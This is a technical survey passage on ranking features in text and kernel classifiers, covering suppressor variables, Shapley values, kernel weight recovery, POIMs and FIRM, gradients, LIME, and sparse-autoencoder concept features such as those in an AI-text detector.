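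Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question what it means to say that a model uses a feature. In one example, x₁ = y − x₂, and x₂ is independent of the label y. The best score is x₁ + x₂, which equals y. For a given y, if x₂ rises, x₁ falls by the same amount and the score stays the same, so the output does not depend on x₂ even though x₂ has the same weight as x₁.

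The spam filter would behave the same way with counts instead of 0/1 features. The best weights would then be +2.60 and −2.60, and adding the whole footer to an email would leave the score unchanged, but adding "scanned" alone would still lower it. Whether the word influences the classifier therefore depends on which changes are possible. The virus scanner can add only the whole footer, while a person writing an email can add any word.

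Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that an explanation should credit a feature only if the feature is associated with the label. They say this is necessary for finding faults in models, making scientific discoveries and choosing interventions. The requirement is reasonable when people treat the ranking as evidence about the world, as in searches for brain regions or genes. It is too strict for predicting how a classifier will respond to edited text.

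It also does not ensure that a ranking includes every word that matters. In the earlier example of reviews that are positive when they contain either "not" or "good" but not both, reviews with "good" have the same average score as reviews without it. The activation pattern and FIRM therefore give both words a value of zero.

### How often do suppressors rank high?

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) objected in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience* that Haufe and colleagues' examples had unusually weak signals. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in a resting patient's brain, divided the recordings at random into two imaginary conditions, and added an artificial signal to some of the electrodes in one condition. The noise was therefore real, but they knew which electrodes carried the signal. They varied the signal's strength and the number of electrodes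 that received it, then trained an SVM and a second linear method that selects whole electrodes.

Electrodes without an added signal sometimes received high weights when the signal was weak, but not when it was strong. In most cases they were unlikely to appear among the top ten. Testing each electrode separately, which researchers often treat as the standard of comparison, also produced false positives when the signal was strong.

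These results suggest that large misleading weights are not inevitable. But Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda counted every electrode without an added signal as a false positive, even if it was a suppressor. They also did not vary the correlations in the noise, which determine how useful a suppressor can be. Their data came from a single patient, and they note that it is hard to tell which combination of signal strength and number of informative features applies to a real problem.

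Wilming, Budding and colleagues likewise say that the practical effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and may differ between fields. They recommend simulations with realistic data from the relevant field.

### Shapley values for correlated words

Explaining how a single document was classified involves the same choice between describing the classifier and describing the data. Shapley values for correlated words depend on which documents one averages over. Researchers often call averaging over all documents "true to the model" and averaging only over documents that share the known words "true to the data".

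For an email that contains both "free" and "scanned", the spam filter's score is 0, and the average score is 0.05. The two methods divide the difference as follows:

| Word | Average over all emails | Average over matching emails |
|---|---|---|
| free | +0.85 | +0.21 |
| scanned | −0.90 | −0.26 |
| Sum | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The first column uses the formula wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ). It reflects what the classifier would do with any combination of words, even one that never occurs in this collection, such as "scanned" without "free".

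For the second column, learning that the email contains "free" raises the expected score from 0.05 to 0.46, and then learning that it also contains "scanned" lowers it to 0. In the opposite order, "scanned" lowers the expected score from 0.05 to 0, and "free" adds nothing because every email with the footer contains it. A word's contribution is its average effect over the two orders. The suppressor's contribution is smaller in magnitude than in the first column but still larger than that of "free". Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues prove for their two-feature problem that neither version gives a suppressor a contribution of zero in general.

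Averaging over matching documents can also credit a word whose weight is zero. If "san" has a weight of 2 and "francisco" a weight of 0, the average over all reviews gives "francisco" no contribution, but the average over matching reviews divides the effect equally between the two words.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that solving the problem requires knowledge of what causes what, as well as data. In their example, a patient's blood sugar depends on diabetes and on breakfast. Under ordinary Shapley values, a large breakfast appears to make diabetes less likely, because it offers another explanation for a high reading. This is collider bias, in which two independent causes become associated once their common effect is known. In the spam example, advertising and the footer are independent causes of the word "free".

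Their method measures a feature's importance while setting the other features by intervention instead of observing them. To score "scanned", we imagine that someone inserts or removes "free" regardless of how the email came about. The presence of "free" is then no evidence about the footer or about spam, so the contribution of "scanned" is exactly zero.

The cc-Shapley method explains the label rather than the output of a trained classifier. An email with both "free" and "scanned" has a 50% probability of being spam, the same as for all emails, so the difference to explain is zero. The ordinary Shapley values are +4.6 percentage points for "free" and −4.6 for "scanned", which sum to zero. If we treat the footer as a cause of "free", cc-Shapley gives +4.6 and 0, which sum to 4.6 instead.

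Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their method requires a known causal graph and does not yet scale to many features, because it fits new models for every combination of features. They tested it on simulated systems with up to eight features and on a dataset of eight proteins. Nobody could draw a reliable causal graph for a vocabulary of 100,000 words, although a small one might be possible for known boilerplate such as a footer.

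### Looking for suppressors in text

The evidence above comes from simulations, small images and brain recordings, so it does not show how often suppressors reach the top of a ranking in text. Clark and colleagues cite one text benchmark for explanations, GECOBench, which concerns gender bias. The faults found earlier in text classifiers, such as the reliance on "Posting" or "spielberg", involved words associated with the class in the training data. Those words were therefore not suppressors, and an activation pattern would probably not remove them.

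There is still good reason to expect suppression in text, because email footers, page headers and quoted messages add the same words to documents of every class. Phrases can have a related effect even without boilerplate. In the earlier example, the pair "very good" had a negative weight although the phrase as a whole raised the score, so reviews that contain the pair could still score higher on average than the rest.

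A simple check is to list beside each top-ranked word its weight, the difference in mean score between documents with and without it, and its frequency in each class. A word with a large weight but nearly equal frequencies is a possible suppressor. The next step is to find the words it often occurs with and read some of the documents that contain them. For "scanned", this would quickly reveal the footer, and deleting the footer from every email before training would remove the problem.

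The check is less reliable for rare words. If a word occurs in 20 emails and 10 of them are spam, the true share of spam among emails with that word could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. An even split in such a small sample therefore does not show that the word is unrelated to the class.

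## How can the features of a kernel classifier be ranked?

A kernel classifier stores a coefficient for each training document, not for each word, so ranking words takes an extra step. If the kernel's features can be listed, the coefficients determine a weight for each one. Otherwise, a ranking has to summarise how the score responds to each word across many documents.

### Recovering the weights from a linear kernel

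The linear kernel is the ordinary inner product, xᵢ·x. Putting it into the formula for the score of a kernel classifier gives

s(x) = Σ αᵢ (xᵢ·x) + b = (Σ αᵢxᵢ)·x + b

The weights are therefore w = Σ αᵢxᵢ. If the features record presence or absence, a word's weight is the sum of the coefficients of the training reviews that contain it. For example, if the only reviews containing "boring" that have nonzero coefficients are three with −0.9, −0.5 and +0.2, its weight is −1.2. The result is an ordinary linear classifier, so its ranking has the same strengths and faults as any other ranking by weight.

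The same step works for other kernels if one can write out the feature vector Φ(x), because then w = Σ αᵢΦ(xᵢ). Zien and colleagues note that this is practical only if the trained classifier uses a limited number of features.

### Words and pairs in a quadratic kernel

The quadratic kernel (x·z + 1)² adds products of two words. Expanding the square gives

(x·z + 1)² = Σ xⱼ²zⱼ² + 2 Σ xⱼxₖzⱼzₖ + 2 Σ xⱼzⱼ + 1

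The second sum runs over all pairs of different words. To find the weights, one replaces x with each training document, multiplies by its coefficient and adds up the results. With 0/1 features, the square of a feature equals the feature itself, so the first and third sums combine:

weight of word j = 3 Σ αᵢxᵢⱼ

weight of the pair j, k = 2 Σ αᵢxᵢⱼxᵢₖ

Take the earlier rule that a review is positive if it contains either "not" or "good" but not both. Suppose there is one training review of each kind, and the SVM has to classify all four correctly with a margin of at least 1. Training then gives these coefficients:

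| Words in the training review | Label | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| neither | negative | −3.33 |
| "not" only | positive | +2.67 |
| "good" only | positive | +2.67 |
| both | negative | −2.00 |

Only the last review contains the pair, so the pair's weight is 2 × (−2) = −4. The weight of "good" is 3 × (2.67 − 2) = +2, and "not" has the same weight. These weights and the bias of −1 are exactly twice those of the linear classifier that had an extra feature for the presence of both words.

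A ranking of these weights puts the pair first. The weight of "good" cannot be interpreted alone, because adding the word raises the score by 2 in a review without "not" and lowers it by 2 in a review with "not". Shapley values measured from an empty document divide the pair's contribution equally between its words, so each word gets 2 − 2 = 0 in a review with both. These zeros correctly reflect that the review scores the same as an empty one, but they do not show that deleting either word would change the label.

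### The scale of the pairs

A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million word pairs. Most of them have a weight of exactly zero, because no training review with a non-zero coefficient contains both words. A review with 100 different words contains 4,950 pairs, so 1,000 such reviews produce at most about five million non-zero weights.

The kernel also fixes the scale of each kind of feature, which affects the ranking through the penalty. Vinge and McKelvey, in *Understanding Support Vector Machines with Polynomial Kernels*, write out the features of the more general kernel (x·z + r)². A pair has the value √2 xⱼxₖ, a single word √(2r) xⱼ and a squared word xⱼ². The penalty affects features with larger values less, so a larger r reduces the penalty for using single words instead of pairs. The choice of r can therefore move single words up or down the ranking relative to pairs. Vinge and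 McKelvey also caution that the coefficients depend on the scale of the original features.

Their formula gives the weight of a pair as √2 Σ αᵢxᵢⱼxᵢₖ, while the expansion above has a factor of 2. The version with √2 is the weight of the scaled feature √2 xⱼxₖ, and the version with 2 is the effect on the score when both words are present. Only the version with 2 is comparable with the weights of a linear classifier that includes word pairs as features.

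Scaling the documents to unit length has an even larger effect. With 0/1 features, the kernel between a review of 100 different words and itself is (100 + 1)² = 10,201, of which pairs of words contribute 9,900. With unit-length vectors, the kernel is (1 + 1)² = 4, of which single words contribute 2 and the squares and pairs together contribute 1. For two different reviews with an inner product of 0.1, single words contribute 0.2 and the squares and pairs 0.01. A quadratic classifier trained on unit-length vectors may therefore make little use of pairs, even if interactions between words matter to the label.

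The same expansion works for higher powers. Vinge, Byttner and Lundström (2025), in *Expanding Polynomial Kernels for Global and Local Explanations of Support Vector Machines*, turn an SVM with a polynomial kernel into a linear model that gives exactly the same scores. The model has one weight for each combination of features, and these weights can be used both to rank features globally and to explain single cases. The documentation of their software, *ExplainPolySVM* (on PyPI), describes a quadratic SVM trained on the 30 standardised features of a breast-cancer dataset, with an accuracy of 97.3%. All but one of the single features ranked above every interaction, which suggests that a linear model would have been enough. For one patient, the explanation was similar to SHAP's in sign and size, although SHAP includes interactions in each feature's contribution and the exact method lists them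 separately.

Text has far more features than this. With 10,000 words and a cubic kernel, there are about 167 billion combinations of three, even after the software merges those that differ only in order. The documentation warns against using many features or a high degree because of memory use and because the model would be hard to understand. For text, a program would at least have to leave out combinations that don't occur in the training documents.

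### Character sequences

In the string kernel of Lodhi and colleagues, each feature is a character sequence, and each occurrence of the sequence adds λⁿ to the feature's value. Here n is the number of characters the occurrence spans, including gaps, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, "c-a-r" has a value of 0.125 in "card" and 0.016 in "custard".

Each weight is again a sum over the training documents. Suppose the training documents are "cat", with a coefficient of +1, and "car", with a coefficient of −1. The sequence "c-a" has the same value in both, so its weight is zero. The weight of "a-t" is λ² = 0.25 and that of "c-t" is λ³ = 0.125, while "a-r" and "c-r" have weights of −0.25 and −0.125.

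This becomes impractical for long documents, because most sequences of a given length occur somewhere in them if gaps are allowed. Sequences without gaps are much easier to list. Lodhi and colleagues found only 8,727 different three-character sequences in a collection of Reuters news stories, excluding very common words.

In *String Kernels for Native Language Identification*, Ionescu, Popescu and Cahill used string kernels of this simpler kind to identify a writer's native language. They combined kernels for sequences of several lengths, and their accuracy was 1.7% above that of the best system in a 2013 competition. The sequences that did most to distinguish the languages were typically word stems, function words, prefixes and suffixes. Some reflected the writers' choice of words, and others how the native language forms words. A feature shorter than a word can capture an ending that a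 writer misuses in many words, whereas a bag of words needs a separate feature for each word.

Such a ranking is harder to read than a ranking of words because the sequences overlap. The misspelling "especial", which suggested a Spanish speaker in the earlier example, contains "espe", "spec", "peci" and many other sequences. The penalty divides the weight among those that usually occur together, so none of them has to rank high. Genomics researchers have developed measures for the same problem, which they face because DNA sequences are long strings of only four letters.

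### How a substring shifts the average score

DNA classifiers often use the weighted-degree kernel, which counts the substrings that two sequences share at the same positions, up to a maximum length. With a maximum length of 2, GATTA and GATCA match in four single letters and two pairs, so the kernel equals 6. A sequence contains only one substring of each length at each position, which makes it easy to recover the classifier's weights for the substrings. *Accurate splice site prediction using support vector machines* (2007) used these weights to find which substrings, at which positions, most help distinguish real splice sites (boundaries where cells cut and rejoin genetic transcripts) from decoys.

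Positional oligomer importance matrices, or POIMs, go beyond the weights. An oligomer is a short piece of DNA. The importance of a substring z at position j is the amount by which its presence shifts the expected score:

Q(z, j) = E[s(X) | z at position j] − E[s(X)]

The expectation is over random sequences, in the simplest case with all four letters equally likely. For example, a classifier might have only two non-zero weights, +1 for GA at position 1 and +1 for AT at position 2. Each substring has a 1/16 chance of occurring at its position, so the average score is 0.125. When GA is at position 1, the score is 1, or 2 if the next letter is T, which has a 25% chance. The average score is then 1.25, so the importance of GA is 1.25 − 0.125 = 1.125. GAT at position 1 gives a score of 2 and an importance of 1.875, so it ranks first even though the classifier has no feature for it.

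FIRM generalises this measure by using the spread of the expected score across a feature's values. For a substring with probability p, FIRM equals the POIM value times √(p / (1 − p)). If all letters are equally likely, this factor is the same for all substrings of the same length, so the two measures rank them in the same order. The order can differ for substrings of different lengths. In the example, FIRM ranks GA (0.29) above GAT (0.24) because GAT is a quarter as likely.

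### The GATTACA experiment

Zien and colleagues tested whether FIRM finds a pattern that the weights miss. They generated random DNA sequences and inserted GATTACA into those of the positive class, at positions that varied around 35 with a standard deviation of 7. In each copy, they replaced one randomly chosen letter with a random letter, which left about a quarter of the copies unchanged. They then trained an SVM on 2,500 sequences from each class, using a version of the weighted-degree kernel that also matches substrings at slightly different positions.

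They then compared the importance of seven-letter substrings at each position, using substrings that differ from GATTACA in every letter as a baseline. The raw weight of GATTACA varied erratically from one position to the next, and substrings that differed from it by one or two letters had essentially random weights. FIRM clearly ranked GATTACA as the most important substring at positions between 20 and 50, and gave substrings with one wrong letter significantly more importance than the baseline.

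The raw weights failed because the complete pattern, GATTACA, is a poor feature. Only about 625 of the positive sequences contain it undamaged, and only about 36 of those have it at the most likely position. Shorter pieces remain intact more often, as GAT does in 68% of the copies, so training gives large weights to many short pieces instead. A sequence with all of GATTACA contains all of those pieces and gets a very high score, which FIRM detects.

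This result is for artificial DNA with a single planted pattern, but the explanation also applies to text. A classifier that uses character sequences can spread the weight of one word over its parts, particularly if the word appears with different endings or spelling mistakes. Averaging the scores of documents that contain the whole word would combine the weights of those parts. The assumption of equally likely letters does not hold for text, since most random strings of letters are not words. One therefore has to average over real documents, and few of these may contain a given sequence.

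POIMs also grow quickly with substring length. In *Opening the Black Box*, Vidovic, Görnitz and colleagues point out that each position has about 1,000 possible substrings of length 5 and about a million of length 10. They therefore search for patterns automatically. Their program starts with a candidate pattern, computes the POIM it would produce, and adjusts the pattern until that POIM resembles the trained classifier's. The search can stop at a pattern that is not the best one.

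### The Measure of Feature Importance

FIRM needs only the classifier's scores, so it works for any kernel and can also rank combinations of words. If the four kinds of review in the "not" and "good" example are equally common, FIRM gives each single word an importance of 0, the presence of both words −0.58, and the presence of exactly one +1.

In *Feature Importance Measure for Non-linear Learning Algorithms*, Vidovic, Müller and colleagues (2016) extended this approach to single cases. To explain one document, their Measure of Feature Importance averages the score over sampled documents that have the same value of a feature as that document. For the whole classifier, the basic version computes the covariance between the feature and the score, as the activation pattern does. A second version uses kernels to detect other kinds of dependence, so it could find a word that makes scores more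 variable without changing their average.

The researchers say that the measure can detect features that matter only through interactions with others, but this depends on what one counts as a feature. In the "not" and "good" example, scores of +1 and −1 are equally likely whether or not a review contains "good". No measure that compares "good" alone with the score can detect a connection, so one would have to test the two words as a pair.

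In an experiment with handwritten digits and an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, the measure highlighted the pixels that would turn a 3 into an 8. Blurring the highest-ranked pixels reduced accuracy much faster than blurring random ones. In another experiment, on artificial DNA with two planted patterns, the measure highlighted the letters of those patterns in single sequences. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of samples, so the researchers used 1,000. A vocabulary of rare words would need many more samples for each word to appear in enough documents.

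### The gradient of a Gaussian kernel

The Gaussian kernel is k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where γ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. It corresponds to infinitely many features, so one cannot list their weights, and there is no single weight for each word. One can still ask how the score changes when a word's value rises slightly in a particular document. The derivative of the kernel with respect to xⱼ is 2γ(xᵢⱼ − xⱼ)k(xᵢ, x), which gives

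∂s/∂xⱼ = 2γ Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)(xᵢⱼ − xⱼ)

Each training document with a positive coefficient contributes a term to the derivative that points towards that document's value of the word, and each one with a negative coefficient contributes a term that points away from it. Nearby documents get more weight. For a linear classifier, the derivative is wⱼ everywhere.

The sign of this gradient can differ between documents. If one trains a Gaussian SVM on the four reviews with "not" and "good", choosing γ so that the kernel is 0.5 for reviews that differ in one word, the coefficients are +4 for the positive reviews and −4 for the negative ones. The gradient for "good" is then:

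| Words in the review | Score | Gradient for "good" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −1 | +1.39 |
| "not" only | +1 | −1.39 |
| "good" only | +1 | +1.39 |
| both | −1 | −1.39 |

If the four kinds of review are equally common, the average gradient for "good" is zero, so ranking by it would put the word last. The average of the absolute values, 1.39, shows that the word matters but not that its effect depends on "not". The gradient at the average document is also zero. Zien and colleagues use the gradient at the average input to approximate FIRM for Gaussian kernels, but in text the average document contains a small amount of every word and resembles no real document.

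A gradient also describes the effect of a small change, but a word in a 0/1 representation is either present or absent. Adding "good" to an empty review raises the score by 2, not by 1.39.

### Local gradients in practice

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, used gradients of the predicted class probability as explanations. In a dataset of iris flowers, they separated one species from two others. The explanations for the two others pointed in opposite directions, because one has smaller petals than the first species and the other has larger ones. A global ranking that gives petal size a single sign could not express this.

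Their main experiment used features that resemble word counts. They represented 6,512 chemical compounds by how often each of 142 molecular substructures occurs, and trained a Gaussian process, a probabilistic kernel method, to predict which compounds cause mutations. They used 2,000 compounds for training and calculated gradients for the rest. The ranking of substructures by average gradient agreed well with established chemistry. Nine of the ten substructures known to promote mutations were near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The tenth ranked 81st, probably because very few compounds contained it. The five substructures known to counteract mutations had a mean rank of 138.

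The average still hid an important exception in steroids. Epoxides, a group of substructures that usually promote mutations, had slightly negative gradients in almost all steroids, but positive gradients in almost all the other compounds that contained them. Chemists already knew that steroids are immune to this effect. In text, a word could likewise count against one kind of product and in favor of another, and its average gradient would mostly reflect the more common kind.

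Gradients can also mislead for individual documents. When a document is far from all the training documents, every kernel value approaches zero and an SVM's score approaches the bias. Baehrens and colleagues show that the gradient can then point towards the wrong class. It can also be zero where a feature matters a lot, for example in the middle of a class that lies between two groups of the other class. For SVMs, they therefore use the gradients of a second classifier, which is fitted to imitate the SVM and estimate class probabilities. On handwritten digits, the two classifiers disagreed on 2% of the test images. The distance problem is smaller for tf-idf vectors scaled to unit length, because two such vectors are never more than √2 apart.

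### When a Gaussian classifier is nearly linear

Unit length has another useful consequence. The squared distance between two vectors is then 2 − 2x·x′, so the Gaussian kernel becomes

k(x, x′) = e^(−2γ) × (1 + 2γ(x·x′) + 2γ²(x·x′)² + …)

With γ = 0.5 and an inner product of 0.1, the linear term in the brackets is 0.1 and the quadratic term is 0.005. If γ is small, one can drop everything after the linear term and rank the words by the approximate weights 2γe^(−2γ) Σ αᵢxᵢ. Comparing the scores of the resulting linear classifier with those of the original on held-out documents shows whether the approximation is good enough. If it is not, one can keep the quadratic term and recover weights for pairs of words.

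Vinge and McKelvey mention such shortened series as a way to understand Gaussian SVMs, and the *ExplainPolySVM* documentation lists them as a planned addition. Soto, Torrado and Huertas (2026) instead study SVMs whose kernels consist of a limited number of polynomials from the start, so the number of features is always finite.

### Dividing the score among letters

For DNA classifiers that allow gaps in matching substrings, GkmExplain divides the SVM's score among the individual letters of a sequence. Changing each letter in turn and recording the effect is slow, and Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, explain that it can miss important letters when the score has levelled off. Deleting words one at a time can also miss important words. If either "superb" or "excellent" is enough to bring a classifier's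 output to its maximum, deleting only one of them changes nothing.

*Cross-platform motif discovery and benchmarking to explore binding specificities* (2025) used GkmExplain to find patterns where proteins bind to DNA, and describes it as a modified form of integrated gradients. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in the feature. The contributions add up to the difference between the two inputs' scores. In the quadratic classifier for "not" and "good", the gradient for "good" falls steadily from +1.33 to −1.33 between an empty review and one with both words. The average is zero, so "good" contributes zero, which matches its Shapley value.

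Prakash and colleagues compared 19 versions of such methods on five simulated datasets, with known patterns placed at the positions where they occur in real DNA. They trained a gapped-substring SVM and two neural networks on each dataset, then tested how well the explanations separated the letters inside the patterns from those outside. GkmExplain's results for the SVM were close to the best explanations of the weaker neural network. These results depend on the classifiers as well as the explanation methods, because an explanation cannot reveal a pattern that the classifier has not learned.

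One could similarly divide the score of a character-based text classifier and add up the contributions of the letters in each word. However, the evidence for GkmExplain comes from DNA, where the important patterns are short and the alphabet has four letters.

### LIME on compressed newsgroup posts

LIME works with any kernel because it uses only the classifier's outputs. ELI5's *TextExplainer*, a tutorial for a Python library, applies LIME to a classifier of posts from four newsgroups. The classifier reduces the tf-idf values of words and word pairs to 100 numbers per post, each a weighted combination of all the original features, and passes these to an SVM with a Gaussian kernel. It classifies 89% of the test posts correctly.

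The SVM gave a post about kidney stones a 0.995 probability of belonging to the medical newsgroup. Deleting "recall", "kidney", "stones", "medication", "pain" and "tech", which LIME had highlighted, lowered this probability to 0.376. LIME's simple model assigned the same label as the SVM to 98.6% of new shortened versions of the post, weighted by their closeness to the original.

This was an easy test, because the classifier is close to linear. Its γ is 0.02 and the compressed vectors have a length of at most 1, so the quadratic term of the kernel is at most 2% as large as the linear one. One could recover approximate weights for the 100 numbers and, since the compression is linear, convert them into weights for words. This would rank the words globally, which LIME's explanation of one post does not do.

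The tutorial also gives two examples in which LIME fails. In one, an artificial classifier assigned a post to the medical newsgroup if the number of characters was odd or the post contained "medication". LIME found the word but not the length rule, and LIME's agreement with the classifier fell to 79%, which would alert a careful user.

The other failure is harder to notice. The classifier used sequences of four or five characters, but LIME deleted whole words. Its predictions still matched the classifier's 92% of the time, and its explanation was plausible. A version of LIME that removed single characters showed that only the first part of "medication" mattered. Even with 50,000 altered texts, this version matched the classifier only 86% of the time, and explaining one post took longer than training the classifier. The match was highest, at 99.9%, when LIME changed at most three characters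 per text. Nearly all of these texts kept their original label, so a model could predict the labels well without learning which characters mattered. LIME's probability estimates in this setting were poor.

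## Are weights easier to interpret when the features are concepts instead of words?

A phrase can have a clear weight and still be hard to interpret. In speeches to the US Congress, "oil companies" is typical of Democrats, but the phrase alone does not show whether they attacked or defended the companies. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) obtained a more informative feature, criticism of oil companies or their practices, from the same kind of data. Such features come from the internal activations of language models, and some recent classifiers use them in place of words.

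### From activations to described features

A language model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a long vector of numbers, called activations. One of these numbers can respond to several unrelated things, so its weight in a classifier would be hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts the vector x into a longer vector h with few non-zero entries, then reconstructs x from it:

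h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

The function σ typically replaces negative values with zero. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |hⱼ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second is an L1 penalty on the feature values instead of on a classifier's weights. Each entry of h is a feature, and ideally it is active (non-zero) only when one recognisable concept is present. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) converted the 768 activations per token of a news classifier into 6,144 features, of which only eight could be active at once.

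The features have no names at first, so a separate language model describes each one by comparing texts in which it is strongly active with texts in which it is weak or inactive. An L1 logistic regression can then give each feature a weight, as it would for words.

### A detector of AI-written text

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this approach to make a detector whose decisions people can inspect. They built it in four stages:

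1. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to distinguish human from AI-written text.
2. They trained sparse autoencoders on its activations at four layers, with 16,384 features per layer. For each document, they kept the highest value that each feature reached on any token.
3. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote a description of each feature in at most 20 words. It then used the description to guess how strongly the feature was active in 50 documents. The rank correlation between the guesses and the true levels is the description's score, and the researchers discarded features with a score below 0.7.
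4. They trained an L1 logistic regression on the remaining features.

They also built two versions from the original Gemma model, without training it to detect AI text. One used existing autoencoders trained on general text, and the other used the same autoencoders after further training on human-written and AI-written documents.

The training data were about 610,000 texts from the COLING collection. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. The first results column covers texts from the same sources as the training data, and the other three cover texts from different sources.

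| Classifier | COLING, same sources | COLING, first new set | COLING, second new set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic features | 77.9 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Neural detector | 98.0 | 86.8 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Concepts from the neural detector | 96.8 | 84.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Concepts from original Gemma, general autoencoders | 89.4 | 88.6 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Concepts from original Gemma, adapted autoencoders | 91.0 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

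The version that used concepts from the neural detector kept most of that detector's performance. However, a detector that can lead to accusations must rarely flag human writing. At a threshold that flagged 5% of human texts, this version caught 49% to 68% of the AI texts from new sources, compared with 53% to 78% for the neural detector. The adapted version from the original Gemma caught 84% to 92%.

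The linguistic baseline has over 930 features, such as punctuation marks, parts of speech and function words. Replacing its linear classifier with the tree-based XGBoost raised its F1 on familiar sources from 77.9% to 87.1%, so part of its weakness there came from the linear classifier. XGBoost made less difference to the concept features, and Dugan and colleagues infer that the effects of these features are mostly additive. This makes a list of separate contributions a more reasonable summary.

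### Reading one decision and the whole classifier

To explain a decision, the detector lists the features with the largest contributions wⱼxⱼ and highlights the tokens that activate them. In one example, the adapted version gave a peer review written by GPT-4o a score of +1.55, or an 82% probability of being AI-written. The largest contributions were:

| Description, shortened | Contribution |
|---|---|
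| "innovative" and similar words | +0.27 |
| phrases predicting influence on researchers | +0.22 |
| verbs introducing research contributions | +0.22 |
| "particular" and "particularly" | +0.19 |

Fifteen smaller features that the explanation did not name added 0.88 in total, more than three times the largest contribution. The highlighted passages also need careful interpretation, because each feature keeps only its highest value. If the passage where a feature is strongest is removed, the feature takes its value from the next strongest passage.

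Dugan and colleagues rank features for the whole classifier by their average contribution, which is the average change in the score when a feature is set to zero. The table shows some of the top features of two detectors for peer reviews, one trained on reviews by GPT-4o and the other on reviews by Llama. Dugan and colleagues use a stricter description threshold of 0.85 here.

| Detector | Description, shortened | Average contribution | Human reviews | AI reviews |
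|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | questions asking for more detail | +1.00 | 1,400 | 79,922 |
| GPT-4o | double colons after bold headings | +0.67 | 11 | 54,293 |
| GPT-4o | "I" at the start of a sentence | −0.92 | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| Llama | "thorough" | +0.99 | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Llama | "seem" or "seems", expressing an opinion | −0.81 | 59,993 | 1,133 |

Many of these concepts are single words or punctuation marks, which a bag of words could also include. All the trained detectors, even the one with linguistic features, were nearly perfect on reviews from the models they had trained on, and the researchers suspected that formatting or other quirks of the dataset made the task too easy. On general text, the top features of the version with general autoencoders included HTML attributes and software licences, which reflect a document's source more than its style. Dugan and colleagues point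 out that a formatting habit can be legitimate evidence if AI systems have it consistently. The ranking lets readers judge this case by case, but they still need to know how the texts were produced.

### From features to hypotheses

Movva and colleagues used concept features to find what predicts an outcome, not to explain a finished classifier. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one vector per text, adjusted the L1 penalty until exactly 20 features had non-zero weights, and had GPT-4o describe those features. To test the descriptions, they had a second model mark which new texts fitted each one, then used a regression to check whether these marks predicted the outcome.

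Across datasets of headline clicks, restaurant ratings and congressional speeches, 45 of the 60 descriptions were significant predictors, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. For example, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question got fewer. For the speeches, 300 phrases from an earlier study predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant descriptions from a larger run raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant alongside the phrases. This is good evidence that the descriptions contained predictive information that counts of these phrases missed.

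Movva and colleagues also prove how accurate a description must be for the feature's association to carry over to it. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, measured from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a feature or concept. Then

|S(description) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / m

Precision is how often the feature is active when a text fits the description, and recall is how often a text fits the description when the feature is active. m is the share of texts where the feature is inactive or the share of texts that do not fit the description, whichever is smaller.

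Suppose a feature is active in 10% of texts and has S = 0.30. If its description has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8, the bound is 0.22, so the description's S is at least 0.08. If precision falls to 0.5, the bound rises to 0.60 and no longer guarantees any association. The description may still predict the outcome, but only a test on new texts can show whether it does.

### Do concept features improve a linear classifier?

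Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers that use concept features with ordinary classifiers of a language model's activations on 113 two-class tasks. They tested whether adding concept features to the available methods improved performance when the method for each task was chosen on validation data. With plentiful, balanced data, concept features were chosen for 14 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also didn't improve average performance when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

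On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, concept features often generalised worse than plain logistic regression. In one task, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on the French translation, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

These results seem to conflict with the detector's strong performance on new sources, but that advantage may come from the Gemma activations and not from the concepts. Dugan and colleagues did not compare the detector with an ordinary linear classifier trained on the same original activations. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, the results depended heavily on the baseline. When they took each feature's highest value across all tokens, as the detector does, concept features outperformed baselines that used only the last token on 19.6% of tasks.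 This fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine information from all tokens.

Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, reconcile the positive and negative findings by distinguishing two purposes. Concept features may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but they are especially useful for discovering unknown ones. Kantamneni and colleagues did use them to find a fault in a dataset. One feature distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops, which the AI texts were more likely to end with. However, applying plain logistic regression to millions of other tokens showed that the regression also relied on punctuation.

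### Which problems of word weights return?

Unlike word counts, activations have no natural unit such as one occurrence. In the AI-text detector, their highest values differed between features by several orders of magnitude. Dugan and colleagues therefore divided each feature by its root mean square before training, so that the penalty would affect features more evenly. They then converted the weights back to the original units, which makes the final weights unsuitable for ranking but leaves the contributions unchanged.

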